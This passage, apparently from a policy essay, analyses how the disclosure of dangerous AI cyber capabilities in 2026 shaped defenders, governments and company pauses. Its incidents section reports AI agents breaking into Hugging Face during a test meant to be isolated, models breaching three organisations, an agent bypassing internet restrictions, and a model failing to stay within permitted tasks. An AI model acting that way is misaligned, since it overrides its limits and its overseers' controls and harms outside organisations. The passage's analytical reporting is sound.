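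Reactions in China varied. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes a commentary by Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, that was pessimistic about the prospects of open developers with weaker models. In the economic models of research races, a competitor that learns it is far behind may give up, and the news could have discouraged some start-ups in that way. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many people in the industry were still focused mainly on American chip restrictions and China's existing rules on AI.

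Zhou mainly feared "one-way transparency", in which American organisations could scan the software China depends on while Chinese companies had nothing similar. His complaint was about who had access to the model, more than about such a model being possible. Anthropic could not have safely satisfied him, because releasing the model to everyone would have given the capability to criminals too. But it could have described the model differently. Anthropic named China among the states behind cyberattacks and wrote that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead. That gave foreign officials good reason to see the finding as part of a contest between countries.

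### What defenders and governments did

Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company among the partners, said the leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, but said the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

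Some of the increase probably came from a larger budget. With up to $100 million in credits, the partners could search far more code than before, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Recorded flaws also still have to be patched, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that organisations have long taken weeks or months to install patches. Schools, hospitals and utilities that rely on old systems may have no patch to install.

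The partners could have done most of this work without a public announcement, because they needed access to the model, not publicity. But keeping it quiet would have been difficult. If 20 people at each of 51 organisations had known, more than 1,000 people would have shared the secret. Under the earlier assumptions, that gives a 22% chance of a leak within three months. The sudden burst of urgent patches would also have given attackers a clue. Anthropic might have kept the model secret for at least a few months, which is about how long its public lead over OpenAI lasted.

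Organisations outside the programme benefited most from the announcement itself. California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, soon issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), marked for unrestricted sharing, so a town water company or a small bank could read it. The bulletin gave the wrong date for the announcement but correctly explained why Anthropic was restricting the model. In Britain, AISI used its results to urge organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs.

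By 6 October, Anthropic had created three levels of access to its most capable models for qualifying security professionals, and Project Glasswing's members were to move to one of them. Considerably more defenders had access than in April, and that expansion came as other developers' models also became more capable. The period of restricted access therefore did roughly what Anthropic had intended, although nobody has measured how many attacks it prevented.

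The American government's reaction was less orderly. In March, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to Just Security, Mythos Preview led the administration to reconsider, and several agencies were soon testing the model despite the ban. The White House was reportedly considering an order to vet new models before release. CAISI agreed with three more companies to examine their models before release. If those agreements lead to serious tests, they will be one of the announcement's better consequences.

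The administration also tried to limit access to the capability. It reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations to Project Glasswing. In June it ordered the company to suspend exports of a less powerful version of Mythos to all foreign countries and foreign nationals, citing national security. Zhou cited that order as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly. European governments, largely left out, asked why a private American company should make decisions with such a large effect on their security. They could at least object because Anthropic had announced the model publicly instead of telling only the White House.

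Governments showed more interest in testing and also treated Mythos Preview as an advantage to guard, both of which models of races would suggest. Just Security expected the same mixture in China, where companies would feel more pressure to keep up and the government would have more reason to negotiate. When Trump and Xi met again in September, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Several other alarming events had happened by then, so the agreement can't be attributed to Mythos Preview alone.

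### OpenAI's warnings about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced its next major finding in stages. The company's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, sort dangerous abilities into levels, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 High for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the higher level, Critical. Reuters reported the statement in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers.

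This was close to the partial disclosure that Shevlane and colleagues had recommended, because a threshold reveals less than a score. The first statement revealed even less, since a company may be unable to rule something out because its tests aren't good enough. Rivals learned that OpenAI thought it might have a very capable model, which any rival that had followed the news since April would already have assumed by August.

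Defenders had 27 days between the first warning and the start of the release, much too little time if a hospital needs four months to repair its systems, as in the earlier example. But OpenAI did not give everyone the dangerous ability on 3 September. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capability. The hospital needs to finish its repairs before attackers get past those safeguards or obtain a similar model without any, and nobody, including OpenAI, can say when that will be.

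It is too early to say whether the announcement made rivals train more powerful models, because a training run that a competitor approved in August in response to Astra might not produce anything public until 2027. The two-day gap between confirmation and release suggests a limit to the argument for announcing. If a company has settled its plans before it publishes, the public learns of a dangerous capability too late to have much influence over what the company does with it.

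### Incidents and pauses

Between the first reports on Mythos Preview and the warnings about Astra, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and happened during what was supposed to be an isolated test of cyber abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

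Testers can decide whom to tell about a capability finding, but in this incident the victim knew first. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The attack also showed what the agents would do without being asked to attack Hugging Face, whereas AISI had measured what a model could do when told to attack.

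The pauses that summer mostly followed incidents. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It later halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

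OpenAI paused again in September after another agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. This time it stopped training and other uses of its most capable models wherever tools were involved, with some exemptions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

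This pattern fits Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which firms hold back when a disaster threatens their own profits. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to models that could break into other people's networks, but continued development. When agents ignored their instructions, exposing the companies themselves to blame, the companies stopped some of the training. The one partial exception came with the 7 August statement, when OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls.

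Publicity can't have caused that pause, because OpenAI announced it together with the finding. The effect of publicity in the other cases is less clear. OpenAI knew about its agents' part in the July attack more than a month before METR published its investigation, so it had a reason to stop that didn't depend on publicity. But after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, customers, journalists and politicians were waiting to see what OpenAI would do. If only its own staff had known, OpenAI might have paused for less time, or fixed the test and continued.

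The calls for a general slowdown also had several causes. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, eleven days after OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating and two months after the attack on Hugging Face. He also wrote that AI systems were beginning to improve themselves, a separate concern from hacking. Altman agreed with him. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, though his own company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. At least among these executives, months of frightening news had not produced the urge to go faster that the argument against announcing predicts. However, they risked little by endorsing restraint as long as nobody held them to it.

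In September, President Trump still said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he promised never to stifle AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* and CBS News's report on his talks with Xi. His refusal is weak evidence that publicity had pushed him towards a race, because his administration had already left safeguards to the companies before April. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce.
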